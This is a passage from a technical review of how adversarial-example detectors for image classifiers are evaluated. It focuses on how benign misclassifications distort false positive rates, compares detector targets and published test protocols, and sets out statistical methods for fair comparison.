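The evidence comes from small networks and simple images, and the exact manifold was known only for the synthetic letters. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, most on-manifold examples looked unrealistic because the generator was not good enough.

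Ford and colleagues link attacks to errors under noise, which also takes images off the manifold, while Stutz and colleagues find that the success of ordinary attacks barely depends on the error rate on clean images. The two results are compatible because a network can do well on clean images and badly on noisy ones. In Ford and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network was 95% accurate on clean images, but even a network trained on noise reached only 77.5% on noisy test images with σ = 0.15.

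Clean images can cause false alarms when they share features with attacked images. A clean photograph of a cat that looks like a dog can be misclassified with a small margin, as an attacked image can, even though it contains no unnatural pattern. A photograph from a noisy camera may have the wrong label, the small margin and an unnatural pattern.

### The turbidity argument

Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns* that many supposed attack detectors actually detect classification errors. They call an input "turbid" if the classifier gets it wrong and "clear" if the classifier gets it right. A standard experiment starts with benign images, creates an adversarial copy of each, and checks whether a score separates the two sets. Every successful attack is turbid, but only a few of the benign images are, so a score that separates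 turbid inputs from clear ones will appear to detect attacks. Echauz and colleagues doubt that an attacker's intent leaves any measurable trace.

They illustrate the argument with a classifier that has one input and two classes:

1. The input x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −10 and 10.
2. The true label is the sign of x + ξ, where ξ is random noise from the standard logistic distribution. The probability that the label is positive is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).
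3. The best possible classifier predicts the sign of x. Its probability of error is 1 / (1 + e^|x|), which is 50% at the boundary, 12% at a distance of 2 and 0.7% at a distance of 5. The average is 6.9%, so the accuracy is 0.93.
4. The detector assumes that errors and correct classifications are equally common and raises an alarm where an error is more likely. This happens when |x| is below ln(0.9307 / 0.0693), or 2.597, which is the same as a confidence below 93%.

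This model contains no attacks, but the detector would still do well in the standard experiment. If a tester mistook a set of ordinary errors for attacks and compared them with a random sample of inputs, the detection rate would be 90% at a false positive rate of 26%, and scoring inputs by their closeness to the boundary would give an AUROC of 0.88. If the tester compared the supposed attacks only with other benign misclassifications, the AUROC would fall to 0.5, because both groups would have the same distribution.

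The next step in the argument concerns what to do after an alarm. Echauz and colleagues reason that if the detector is right and the input is adversarial, the system should contradict the classifier. With two classes, that means reversing the label. For 10,000 inputs, the model gives these numbers on average:

| | Original label wrong | Original label right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 621 | 1,976 | 2,597 |
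| No alarm | 72 | 7,331 | 7,403 |
| Total | 693 | 9,307 | 10,000 |

Reversing the label on every alarm corrects 621 errors but creates 1,976 new ones, so accuracy falls from 0.93 to 0.795. Echauz and colleagues, who report this drop, conclude that protecting a classifier against isolated adversarial examples is a misguided goal.

That conclusion depends on the decision to reverse the labels. In this model, an alarm means that an error is more likely than usual, but the original label is still right 76% of the time. If the system abstains on the same inputs instead, it withholds 26% of its labels and catches 90% of the errors. The labels it still gives are 99.0% accurate, compared with 93% before. However, it also withholds 1,976 correct labels, or about three for every error caught. That could be acceptable if a person can check the images with little effort, but far too many if not.

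Echauz and colleagues also suggest that anyone who could detect errors accurately would already have used that ability to improve the classifier's training. Their own model weakens this point, because its classifier is already the best possible and more training could not remove errors caused by random noise. An input's distance from the decision boundary still shows how likely such an error is, so a detector can identify doubtful labels without being able to correct them.

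Reversing labels makes more sense during a large attack. Suppose attacks raise the share of errors to half of inputs, and these errors have the same distribution as before. About 81% of alarms would then be on errors, up from 24%, and reversing the flagged labels would raise accuracy from 50% to 84%. This is why Echauz and colleagues recommend responding to sustained attack campaigns instead of individual attacks.

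Their experiments give only limited support to the idea that attacks and benign misclassifications look alike. In a test on handwritten digits, the scores of images from the Carlini-Wagner attack clustered around the boundary, as the model predicts for errors. However, the network misclassified only two of the 2,400 unaltered images, too few for a comparison.

Echauz and colleagues also tested a network that classifies computer files as clean or malicious. The attack added bytes to the end of a file until the network gave the wrong answer with more than 97% confidence. None of the 1,036 attacked files had a score between −4 and 4, so the attacks avoided the region where the one-dimensional model predicts most errors. They acknowledge that watching for unusually many low-confidence scores would not reveal these attacks.

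### Where attacks and benign misclassifications differ

An attacker can choose how confident the classifier will be in its error. In the one-dimensional model, only about 7% of benign errors have a confidence above 95%, while FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack can all routinely produce errors with confidence that high. However, high confidence does not prove that an image is an attack, since most correctly classified images have it too.

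Some benign misclassifications are also highly confident. *Err on the Side of Texture* (2024) studied unaltered images of this kind, which it calls natural adversarial examples. (*Facial Attributes* uses nearly the same name for misclassified images that a tiny change can correct.) *Err on the Side of Texture* attributes the confident errors to the images' textures, which closely matched the predicted class instead of the true class.

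The perturbation itself may also leave a trace. The large response to flipping that Bahat and colleagues measured could be one example, perhaps because an attacker tunes the perturbation to particular pixels and flipping the image moves it to others. But such traces are not guaranteed. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors and concluded that the properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not intrinsic to them.

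*SafetyNet* (2017) found that attacks that made the network highly confident in the wrong label tended to produce more abnormal activity inside it, which made them easier to detect than low-confidence attacks. Low-confidence attacks most resemble a typical benign misclassification, so a detection threshold low enough to catch them is likely to flag many ordinary errors as well.

Benign misclassified images can also differ from attacks by containing real features of the wrong class. *Two Souls in an Adversarial Image* (Kiani, Awan and colleagues, 2021) presents Argos, a detector that redraws parts of an image to fit the predicted label and checks whether the result still matches the original. Argos raised no alarm when a CIFAR-10 classifier labelled a tanker truck "airplane", because the truck's metal tank looked like an airplane wing and the redrawn images were reasonably consistent with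 the photograph. It did flag an airplane that the classifier had labelled "ship".

Kiani and colleagues argue that benign misclassifications are more likely than attacks to contain features of the wrong class. An attacker usually starts with an image that clearly shows its true class and changes it as little as possible, so the content still contradicts the new label. Two photographs are too few to establish how often this happens, but the texture results support the argument. Argos also detected attacks better than benign misclassifications, as we would expect if the argument is correct.

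This difference is smallest for pairs of classes that are easily confused. Kiani and colleagues describe an attacker who starts with a long-haired cat that already looks like a dog and forces the label "dog". The label fits much of what the image shows, so Argos is less likely to raise an alarm. A detector that relies on a mismatch between image and label would have the same difficulty if the classifier mistook an unaltered photograph of that cat for a dog.

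## Deciding whether an alarm on a benign misclassification is false

In the running example of 10,000 benign images, suppose the detector's 500 alarms fall on exactly the 500 images that the classifier mislabelled. Whether these alarms are false depends on the detector's target, meaning what an alarm is supposed to indicate. All 500 are false for a security team looking for attackers, but correct for an engineer trying to stop wrong labels, since they catch every wrong label and flag nothing else.

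### Three targets

A detector's target can be to flag only attacks, to flag any wrong label, or to give a three-way verdict of "correct", "benign error" or "attack". The table shows how alarms and silence are scored under each target for the four groups of input. Under the three-way verdict, any verdict other than "correct" counts as an alarm.

| Input | Response | Attacks only | Any wrong label | Three-way verdict |
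|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified benign input | Alarm | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm |
| | Silence | Right | Right | Right |
| Benign misclassification | Alarm | False alarm | Right | Right if "benign error", wrong cause if "attack" |
| | Silence | Right | Missed error | Missed error |
| Successful attack | Alarm | Right | Right | Right if "attack", wrong cause if "benign error" |
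| | Silence | Missed attack | Missed error | Missed attack |
| Failed attack | Alarm | Right | False alarm | Right only if "attack" |
| | Silence | Missed attack | Right | Missed attack |

The attacks-only and any-wrong-label targets give opposite scores only on benign misclassifications and failed attacks. A test that contains only correctly classified benign images and successful attacks therefore can't show which target a detector meets.

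Published detectors differ in their targets. *GAT* (2019) gives each class its own detector. The one for "dog" separates natural images that the classifier labels "dog" from attacked images that it mislabels "dog". An unaltered image of a cat labeled "dog" belongs with the natural images, so an alarm on it would be false. Chen and colleagues, by contrast, tested their detector on 500 training images that the network misclassified and 500 images with simulated weather, and counted every alarm as a success. It flagged up to 97% of them, compared with about 70% on average for rival detectors. If the target were attacks only, the detector would be worse than its rivals by the same numbers.

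Kiani and colleagues exclude benign misclassifications from their detector's scope, but also write that in safety-critical applications it would be desirable for a detector to report every kind of misbehaviour.

### Attacks only

The main argument for this target is that someone may have to respond to an alarm by tracing the sender or searching for similar inputs, and they would find no attack behind a benign misclassification. If 10 attacks arrived along with the 10,000 images above and the detector caught them all, only 10 of its 510 alarms would lead to an attacker.

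A detector of attacks also has to meet a harder standard than a detector of ordinary errors, which has to work well only on average, because attackers can choose inputs to evade it. For this reason, Bahat and colleagues used a simple fixed score to detect attacks and trained a small neural network to detect natural errors, since no adversary would be searching for loopholes in that network. A single average over both kinds of error would hide this difference in standards.

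The main objection is that intent may have no measurable effect on the input, as Echauz and colleagues suspect. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) lends this some support by arguing that an adversarial example matters because an adversary supplied it, and that the example itself need not be special. Two identical images could then require different verdicts if only one came from an adversary.

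But a detector doesn't need to measure intent if it can recognise the traces of an attack method. *Using Anomaly Feature Vectors for Detecting, Classifying and Warning* (2021) trained a network to tell 11 attack methods apart from one another and from natural CIFAR-10 images. When used only to detect attacks, it was right on 93% of clean images and 96% of attacked ones. It also separated PGD from Carlini-Wagner images almost perfectly. These were standard attacks from a public software toolkit. The experiment put all natural images in one class, so the 93% does not show how often the detector was right on natural images that the classifier had mislabelled.

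Gilmer and colleagues explain why such traces may not last. Any fixed attack procedure produces a particular distribution of inputs, and a defender who sees samples from it can learn to recognise them. If the attacker adapts the procedure to the detector after the defender has chosen it, the defender has no fixed distribution to learn.

### Any wrong label

A wrong label endangers a driver or a patient just as much when no attacker caused it. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues similarly that in critical tasks, such as medical diagnosis and autonomous driving, the goal should be to detect incorrect predictions, whatever their cause.

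Researchers have only partly combined these tasks. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treats error prediction as its own task and leaves adversarial examples to a separate paper. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) assesses misclassifications together with inputs unlike the training data.

*Utilizing Network Features to Detect Erroneous Inputs*, by Gorbett and Blanchard, covers a broader range of errors, including attacks. They trained a linear support vector machine, which separates two groups with a flat boundary, to distinguish correct classifications from four kinds of failure: benign misclassifications, corrupted images such as blurred ones, images of classes the network had never learned, and successful attacks. Its inputs were the values in the network's last hidden layer and the network's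 sorted class probabilities.

The joint detector reached an AUROC of 0.973 on CIFAR-10, 0.957 on Tiny ImageNet (a version of ImageNet with 200 classes and small images) and 0.941 on ImageNet. On the two smaller collections, these results came from networks that had also trained on extra images from outside their classes. With ordinary networks, the joint figures were slightly lower, and the results for each group were as follows:

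| Group compared with correct classifications | AUROC, CIFAR-10 | AUROC, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Benign misclassifications | 0.939 | 0.847 |
| Corrupted images | 0.982 | 0.994 |
| Unseen classes | 0.970 to 1.000 | 0.992 to 0.994 |
| FGSM | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.991 | 0.967 |
| Carlini-Wagner, L∞ | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| PGD | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All groups, one joint detector | 0.969 | 0.931 |

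Every row except the last comes from a detector trained only for that comparison. Benign misclassifications were the hardest group to detect on both datasets, and on Tiny ImageNet the classifier's confidence alone (0.860) detected them slightly better than the trained detector. This weakness isn't visible in the joint score, which pools benign misclassifications with easier groups.

It also hides a failure on PGD images, which the joint detector missed even though a detector trained only on PGD found them easily. The network's confidence averaged nearly 100% on PGD images, above the 86% for correct classifications on Tiny ImageNet, whereas the other failures tended to have lower confidence than correct classifications. Gorbett and Blanchard conclude that PGD needs its own detector, which weakens the case for using one detector for every failure. They also expect an attack aimed at the hidden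 layer to defeat their method.

In another experiment, they trained the support vector machine on FGSM attacks, corrupted images and unseen classes, but no benign misclassifications. It still separated benign misclassifications from correct classifications with an AUROC of 0.863. Leaving these errors out of the training data may therefore not be enough to make a detector respond only to attacks.

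The any-wrong-label target has drawbacks for security. With this target, an alarm doesn't indicate whether an attacker is present, and a failed attack should raise no alarm, even though it may be the only warning before a successful one.

### A three-way verdict

The third option serves both the security team and the safety engineer. The team investigates "attack" verdicts, and the system withholds the label after either an "attack" or a "benign error" verdict. If the detector confuses the two, the system still withholds the wrong label, but the mistake matters more to the security team, which either pursues an attacker who doesn't exist or overlooks a real one.

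Learning the distinction is harder because the two kinds of error share many signs. Gorbett and Blanchard did separate benign misclassifications from FGSM images on CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 1.0, compared with 0.634 for confidence alone. However, their method also scored 1.0 at separating benign misclassifications from corrupted images and from unaltered CIFAR-100 photographs. The CIFAR-100 result is surprising because both sets are ordinary photographs, and a difference in how they were prepared might explain it. The network had also made only 475 benign errors, and FGSM is a simple attack that isn't designed to evade detection.

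Bahat and colleagues consider separating attacks, benign errors and correct classifications in two stages. Their simple score would first reject attacks, and the network trained on natural errors would then check the remaining images. They warn that an attacker could exploit this new stage by making it reject correctly classified images. Labeling benign errors separately also gives attackers a reason to imitate them, if the system responds more mildly to benign errors than to attacks.

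### Two rules that count the error either way

Some published rules fit none of the three targets. They treat the classifier and detector as one system and count a benign misclassification as a failure whether or not the detector raises an alarm.

*KoALA* compares two predictions for each input and raises an alarm when they disagree. A benign input counts as a true negative if the system accepts it with the right label, and as a false positive if the system raises an alarm or gives it a wrong label. An altered input counts as a true positive if the system raises an alarm or gives it the right label, and as a false negative if the system accepts it with a wrong label.

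The false positive rate under this rule is the share of benign inputs that end up with a wrong label or no label. In one test on Tiny ImageNet, it was 2,206 out of 5,000, or 44.12%. The paper gives the same system's accuracy on benign images as 55.88%. The two numbers add up to 100%, so the false positive rate provides no information beyond the accuracy. It also doesn't show how many of the 2,206 images raised an alarm.

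The rule also counts a failed attack that raises no alarm as a detection, so if 30% of attacks failed, a detector that never raised an alarm would have a detection rate of 30%. *KoALA* uses a different rule to compare its detector with others. It takes the attacked images whose originals raised no alarm and measures the share that raise one, so detection rates from the two parts of the paper are not comparable.

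Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines a stricter measure, the robust risk with detection. Let f(x) be the system's output for an image x with true label y, and let ⊥ stand for an alarm. The system fails on x if

f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} for some x̂ within distance ε of x.

The robust risk with detection is the probability that a system fails on a random image. To succeed, the system must give the clean image its correct label, and for every image within distance ε of it, the system must either give that same label or raise an alarm. A wrong label or an alarm on the clean image therefore counts as a failure. The second requirement already rules out the wrong label, because the clean image is within distance ε of itself. The first requirement also rules out alarms on clean images, so a system can't succeed by raising an alarm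 on everything.

That addition is essential to Tramèr's main theorem, which turns a detector that works up to distance ε into a classifier that works up to ε/2. The proof goes as follows:

1. An attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the new classifier uses its label.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that label.
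3. The search must succeed, because x itself lies within that distance and the detector accepts clean images on which it does not fail.
4. Any image the search finds is within ε of x, so an accepted label must be correct.

The search is far too slow for practical use, but it provides a check on published claims. Tramèr examined 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks.

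Papers rarely report this risk, so Tramèr bounds it by adding the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's error rate on clean images. For a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, the sum is 20% + 19% + 5% = 44%. Tramèr notes that this sum double-counts images that the classifier mislabels and the detector flags. If all the mislabelled images had raised alarms, the bound would drop to 39%.

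Both rules can give different results depending on whether alarms fall on errors or on correct classifications, while the ordinary false positive rate stays the same. In the running example, *KoALA*'s rate and the clean-image part of Tramèr's risk are both 5% if the alarms coincide with the errors and 10% if they all fall on correct classifications. But neither rule rewards a detector for withholding a wrong label on a benign image. A safety engineer would want a rule that did, since no label is usually better than a wrong one.

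### Cases that strain the targets

An attacker may not need to alter an image, because they could find a photograph of a cat that the classifier already labels "dog" and submit it. The photograph is benign by the usual test because it is unaltered, but Gilmer and colleagues would call it adversarial because an adversary supplied it to cause a mistake. They consider one set of rules that lets the attacker submit any input that would look real to a person, and they think convincing practical examples of this setting could exist. An innocent user could submit the same photograph, so a detector meant to flag only attacks can't be right in both cases without information about the sender. If the detector is meant to flag any input that gets a wrong label, an alarm is right in both cases.

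Bahat and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can bypass any detector by substituting a natural image from another class, but reply that a person would easily notice the swap. That argument is convincing when a frog replaces a cat, but weaker when the substitute is a cat that people also mistake for a dog.

The rules split differently on failed attacks, which the classifier still labels correctly. A security team would want an alarm because someone tried to attack the system. Gorbett and Blanchard left failed attacks out of the inputs that their detector should flag, so that the classifier could keep handling images it gets right. *KoALA* and Tramèr accept either response. None of these three rules penalises a detector for missing a failed attack, so a detector can score perfectly under any of them while missing every one.

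Some images have two defensible labels. If a photograph shows both a computer mouse and a keyboard, an alarm on the answer "computer keyboard" is false under all three targets, even if the test set lists only "computer mouse". An attack that changes the label from one to the other has failed, but a test that checks only for a changed label would count it as a success. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), which sets the rules for a contest to fool classifiers of birds and bicycles, avoids the problem by accepting an image only after people confirm that it unambiguously shows one or the other. A tester of benign errors could accept either label or use the same check, but the check would discard ambiguous images, which are among the inputs most likely to cause alarms in use.

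The last case is an attack that changes a dog's label to a nearly identical breed. The new label is wrong and an attacker caused it, so all three targets require an alarm. But the image still fits the label well, which makes the attack hard to detect, and the error may do little harm. Bahat and colleagues find untargeted attacks on ImageNet less interesting for this reason. Kiani and colleagues expect the problem to be rare in security-critical applications, where classes such as traffic signs are usually distinct. However, in one of their own examples, an attack changed a sign's label from "go straight" to "go straight or turn right". These signs look similar, but confusing them could matter a great deal on the road.

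Similarity between classes is therefore a poor guide to how much harm confusing them does. Gilmer and colleagues treat every error alike for simplicity, but they mention earlier security research that assigned a penalty to each possible labelling. A tester could use such penalties to give little weight to a missed change of breed and a lot to a missed change of traffic sign, and could weight benign misclassifications between the same classes in the same way.

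## Building a test set that keeps benign misclassifications

A tester can apply these targets only if the test set still contains the benign images that the classifier got wrong. Attacks should start from correctly classified images, because an image that is already misclassified needs no attack. The tester should therefore filter only the images used to start attacks, and keep every unaltered image as a benign input, whether or not the classifier got it right. Deleting every misclassified image before the experiment begins is simpler, but it also removes all the benign misclassifications from the benign inputs.

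### The steps

1. Take labelled benign images that the classifier did not train on, and divide them into a calibration set and a test set.
2. Run the classifier on the test set and separate correct classifications from benign misclassifications. Have people check the labels of the apparent errors.
3. Attack the correctly classified test images. Save each altered image in the same format as the benign ones, load it again and classify it to see whether the attack succeeded.
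4. For every input, record the true class (the source class, for an attack), the predicted class and the classifier's scores. For an altered image, also record the original, the attack, its settings and what the attacker knew about the detector.
5. Choose the threshold and all other detector settings on data outside the test set, and write them down.
6. Run the detector on the test set, and report the number of inputs and alarms in each of the four groups.

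Training images are unsuitable for calibration because the classifier is unusually confident on them. A threshold based on their scores would be too low and would cause more false alarms on new images than intended. *KoALA* splits its held-out images into equal halves for validation and testing, which leaves 5,000 test images per collection. At 95% accuracy, those test images include only 250 benign misclassifications, and a larger calibration set would leave even fewer.

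The definition of a successful attack in step 3 matters if any attacks start from misclassified images. Aldahdooh and colleagues describe the attacker's goal as changing the label that the classifier gave the original image. *Constructive Noise Defeats Adversarial Noise*, a 2026 paper by Shen, Bi and colleagues on detection for commercial image services, defines untargeted attacks the same way. Under this definition, an alteration that corrects a wrong label would count as a success. Starting only from correctly classified images prevents this.

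Attack software usually works with decimal numbers, while image files store 256 brightness levels, so saving an adversarial image rounds its pixel values and can undo a weak attack. If only the benign images have been rounded, a detector could learn to recognise the format instead of the attack.

Some altered images don't clearly belong to any of the four groups. *Provable Adversarial Detection* includes Gaussian blur, an 8-degree rotation and random changes to five pixels among its attacks. In its examples, a blurred car is classified as a "truck" and a blurred plane as a "bird". A badly focused camera could cause the same errors, so it is best to keep ordinary corruptions as a separate benign group.

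### Which benign images set the threshold

Suppose the detector in the running example flags 215 of the 500 benign misclassifications (43%) and 285 of the 9,500 correctly classified images (3%). It then flags 500 of the 10,000 benign images, or 5%. A tester who sets the threshold to flag 5% of all benign calibration images would expect roughly this overall rate.

A tester who calibrates only on correctly classified images gets a lower threshold, because 5% of those images must raise an alarm. On the test set, that is about 475 alarms. The lower threshold also flags more of the misclassified images. If it flags 52% of them, the total is 475 + 260 = 735 alarms, or 7.35% of all benign images. Both testers could report "a false positive rate of 5%", but the one who left out the errors would catch at least as many attacks, so a comparison of detection rates would favour that tester.

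The choice of benign images for setting the detection threshold should depend on what the detector is meant to catch. If it is meant to catch only attacks, testers should use all benign images, since a deployed system can't remove its own errors from the incoming images. If it is meant to catch any wrong label, they should use only correctly classified images, which also makes it easier to compare classifiers of different accuracy. In both cases, testers should report separate alarm rates for misclassified and correctly classified benign images.

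A threshold set on separate calibration images rarely gives exactly the intended false positive rate on the test set. Vashagh and Razavi-Far, for example, measured 5.55%. Separate thresholds for each predicted label are even less precise. With 200 calibration images per label, chance alone can move each label's false positive rate by about 3 percentage points in either direction.

Shen and colleagues report a rate of exactly 5.00% for their detector on all four image collections, which suggests that they set the threshold on the benign test images. This is a minor fault, because it doesn't use any information about the attacks. Elsewhere they give a constant threshold of 0.5, which would be unlikely to produce exactly 5.00% on every collection.

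### Comparing like with like

Benign misclassifications and attacks often involve different classes. Most benign errors fall within a few pairs of easily confused classes, while attacks with randomly chosen target labels are spread across all pairs. A detector can respond to this difference in classes and appear to recognise tampering.

The 45 pairs in the running example give 90 combinations of a true class and a wrong label. Suppose a tester produces ten successful attacks for each combination, 900 in all. The five most confused pairs contain 300 of the 500 benign misclassifications but only 100 of the attacks. Suppose also that the detector can't recognise tampering, and that it flags 25% of wrong labels within the five pairs, where the label partly fits the image, and 70% elsewhere.

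| Wrong labels | Benign misclassifications | Alarms | Successful attacks | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five most confused pairs | 300 | 75 (25%) | 100 | 25 (25%) |
| Other 40 pairs | 200 | 140 (70%) | 800 | 560 (70%) |
| All | 500 | 215 (43%) | 900 | 585 (65%) |

Within each row, the detector flags attacks and errors at the same rate. Overall, it flags 65% of the attacks and only 43% of the errors, so the totals alone suggest that it responds to attacks.

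A matched comparison removes this effect. The tester takes the 60 benign cats that the classifier labels "dog" and compares them with correctly classified cats that an attacker has changed to "dog". The 50 dogs labelled "cat" need their own comparison, because a detector may treat the two directions differently. To get one figure for the whole test set, the tester can weight the attacks to match the benign errors:

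matched detection rate = Σ_c (n_c / N) d_c

Here c is a combination of true class and predicted class, n_c is the number of benign misclassifications in it, N is the total number of benign misclassifications, and d_c is the share of attacks in that combination that raise an alarm. The example groups the combinations into two rows and gives 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 70% = 43%, the same alarm rate as for the benign errors. Combinations with very few benign errors are best pooled in this way.

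Matching the classes doesn't make the photographs equally ambiguous. A cat that the classifier mistakes for a dog without an attack probably looks more like a dog than the average cat does. A stricter test would start the attacks from cats for which the classifier scores "cat" only slightly above "dog". If the detector separates attacks from errors in the ordinary matched test but not in the stricter one, it is probably responding to how much the cat looks like a dog.

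The tester should not match the groups on confidence in the wrong label, though, because the attacker controls that confidence and a detector may legitimately use it. Matching should remove differences that existed before the attack and leave those the attack produced.

### How published tests treat these images

Four older detectors often serve as baselines. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's output before and after simplifying the image. Kernel density with Bayesian uncertainty, from Feinman and colleagues, combines how unusual an image's features are with how unstable the classifier's prediction is. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an input's neighbours are spread around it, and the Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from an image's features to those typical of each class.

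| Test | Benign misclassifications | Altered images counted as attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing, original test | Not checked | Not checked |
| Kernel density with Bayesian uncertainty, original test | Not checked | Not checked |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality, original test | Not checked | Not checked |
| Mahalanobis detector, original test | Not checked | Not checked |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues, 2021 | Mixed with the other benign inputs | Successful attacks only |
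| *KoALA*, 2025 | Kept, and counted as false positives with or without an alarm | All, and a failed attack counts as detected with or without an alarm |
| Shen and colleagues, 2026 | Not stated in the main text | One altered copy of each clean image; treatment of failed attacks not stated in the main text |
| *Provable Adversarial Detection*, 2026 | Not stated in the main text | Not stated in the main text |

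None of the tests with a stated protocol reports benign misclassifications separately. The omission matters most when the classifier is inaccurate. Shen and colleagues report that their main classifier is 78.8% accurate on ImageNet, so it mislabels about 21% of test images. If those images stayed in the test, they outnumbered the alarms on benign images by about four to one and could account for all of those alarms.

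*Provable Adversarial Detection* also reports an "end-to-end accuracy", which counts a benign misclassification as a failure whether or not it raises an alarm, as the rule in *KoALA* does. The paper's ordinary detection accuracy would count such an image as a mistake only if it raised an alarm.

A selection rule can remove benign errors implicitly, as one experiment in *KoALA* shows. The paper separates the test images that meet the conditions of its theorem from those that don't. One condition is that both of the detector's predictions are correct on the clean image, which excludes every benign misclassification. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 2/255, 3,345 of the 5,000 test images met the conditions. The detector had perfect accuracy on these images, and all 260 false positives were among the other 1,655.

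Results for the older detectors also vary widely between papers. For feature squeezing against PGD on CIFAR-10, Shen and colleagues report 46% detection at a 5% false positive rate, while *KoALA* reports 100% detection, counting only attacks whose originals raised no alarm. *Provable Adversarial Detection* reports 74.4% accuracy on clean and attacked images together, with a threshold set for a 20% false positive rate on training data. The networks and attack settings also differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the tests or determine how feature squeezing treats benign errors.

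### A test without benign images

*Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation* (Ma and Ye, 2025) re-evaluated AmI, a 2018 detector for face recognition. AmI makes a second version of the face classifier by strengthening the neurons linked to features such as the eyes and nose and weakening the rest. It raises an alarm when the two versions give different labels. Ma and Ye found that the original test of AmI contained only attacked images, so a detector that raised an alarm on every input would have scored 100%.

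Ma and Ye also had trouble reproducing the published detection rates. With the setting β at its default value of 60, AmI caught 19% of one kind of patch attack, compared with the published 97%. Lower values of β strengthen the chosen neurons more, and β = 8 reproduced the 97%. Matching the published rates for all six attacks took values between 8 and 19. They infer that the original rates depended on tuning β for each attack. A deployed detector can't be tuned this way, because nobody knows in advance which attack it will face.

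They then ran AmI on images altered with the Carlini-Wagner attack and sorted the results into five cases by comparing the true identity, the classifier's label and the label from AmI's altered version of the classifier.

| Classifier's label | AmI's label | Alarm | Name in the scheme | Images, β = 60 | Images, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Same | No | True negative | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right | Different | Yes | False positive | 10 | 4,948 |
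| Wrong | Right | Yes | True positive | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | Same wrong label | No | False negative | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Another wrong label | Yes | True positive | 6 | 1,320 |
| Total | | | | 4,264 | 6,705 |

The scheme counts an input as an attack if the classifier mislabels it and as benign if the classifier labels it correctly. An unaltered face that the classifier misidentified would therefore count as an attack, and flagging it would count as a true positive. A failed attack counts as a benign input.

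With β at 5, AmI caught all 1,320 images with wrong labels, including the three it had missed at the default setting. It also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Ma and Ye call these false positives, but the images were failed attacks. The test contained no unaltered faces, so it doesn't show how often AmI would flag them, though the 92% rate is good reason to suspect that AmI would flag many.

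The two columns of results can't cover the same images. Their totals differ, and the classifier mislabelled 13 of 4,264 images in one and 1,320 of 6,705 in the other, although changing β doesn't affect its labels. If the smaller set is part of the larger one, at least 3,814 of its 4,251 correctly labelled images raised an alarm at β = 5, compared with 10 at the default. The change in β would then explain most of the increase in alarms.

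The results also varied with the operating system and the software used to run the network. Ma and Ye suggest that two software versions of the same face classifier may label the same image differently. An image could then move from one group to another, so a tester should sort the images using the software that the deployed system will run.

### How many errors are enough

A test set of 10,000 images may contain only a few hundred benign misclassifications, so their alarm rate is much less certain than the overall false positive rate. For a measured rate p among n independent images, an approximate 95% interval extends this far on either side:

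1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 43% of 500 errors raise alarms, the margin of error is 4.3 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 39% to 47%. At the same rate, the margin is about 9 points for the 110 errors between cats and dogs, and 12.5 points for the 60 cats labelled "dog". The 3% rate on 9,500 correctly classified images has a margin of only 0.3 points.

The tester would need about 377 errors to bring the margin for cats and dogs down to 5 points. At 110 errors per 2,000 cats and dogs, that takes nearly 6,900 images of the two classes, or more than 34,000 images if the tester collects all ten classes equally. Collecting only extra cats and dogs is less work, but those images should stay out of the overall false positive rate because they would give the two classes too much weight.

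Generating more attacks helps only up to a point. With 110 benign errors and 110 attacks, both with alarm rates near 43%, the margin of error on the difference between the two rates is about 13 points. Even an unlimited number of attacks would reduce it only to about 9, because the benign errors would still be few. Attacks on the same photograph also aren't independent. The tester can allow for this by resampling the original photographs, keeping all the attacks on each one together, and recalculating the rate each time.

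The formula is unreliable for very small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. Ma and Ye report a detection rate of 100% on the three images that AmI had missed at its default setting, but three successes out of three are compatible with a true rate as low as 29%. Shen and colleagues tested commercial services with 100 clean images. Five alarms in a sample of that size are compatible with a false positive rate from about 2% to 11%.

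## Computing detection rates for each group of inputs

A detector's false positive rate is a weighted average of its alarm rates on benign inputs that the classifier labels correctly and on those it mislabels. The classifier's accuracy determines the weights, so a detector can have very different false positive rates with two classifiers even if neither alarm rate changes.

### The false positive rate as a weighted average

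Let e be the classifier's error rate on benign inputs, a_c the alarm rate on correctly classified ones, and a_m the alarm rate on benign misclassifications. A random benign input is correctly classified with probability 1 − e and then raises an alarm with probability a_c. Otherwise, with probability e, it is misclassified and raises an alarm with probability a_m. Adding the two cases gives

false positive rate = (1 − e) a_c + e a_m.

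In the running example, the detector flags 3% of the correctly classified benign images and 43% of the misclassified ones. The overall false positive rate is 0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 43% = 5%, or 285 + 215 = 500 alarms on 10,000 benign images. The misclassified images make up 5% of the benign images but receive 43% of the alarms. This share equals a_m, the alarm rate on misclassified images, only because the error rate and the false positive rate are both 5%. A tester who excludes the misclassified images would report a false positive rate of 3%.

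If the classifier were only 74% accurate, and the detector still flagged 3% of correctly classified benign inputs and 43% of misclassified ones, the false positive rate would be 0.74 × 3% + 0.26 × 43% = 13.4%. Misclassified inputs would account for 83% of the false positives. If the test excluded them, the measured false positive rate would still be 3%.

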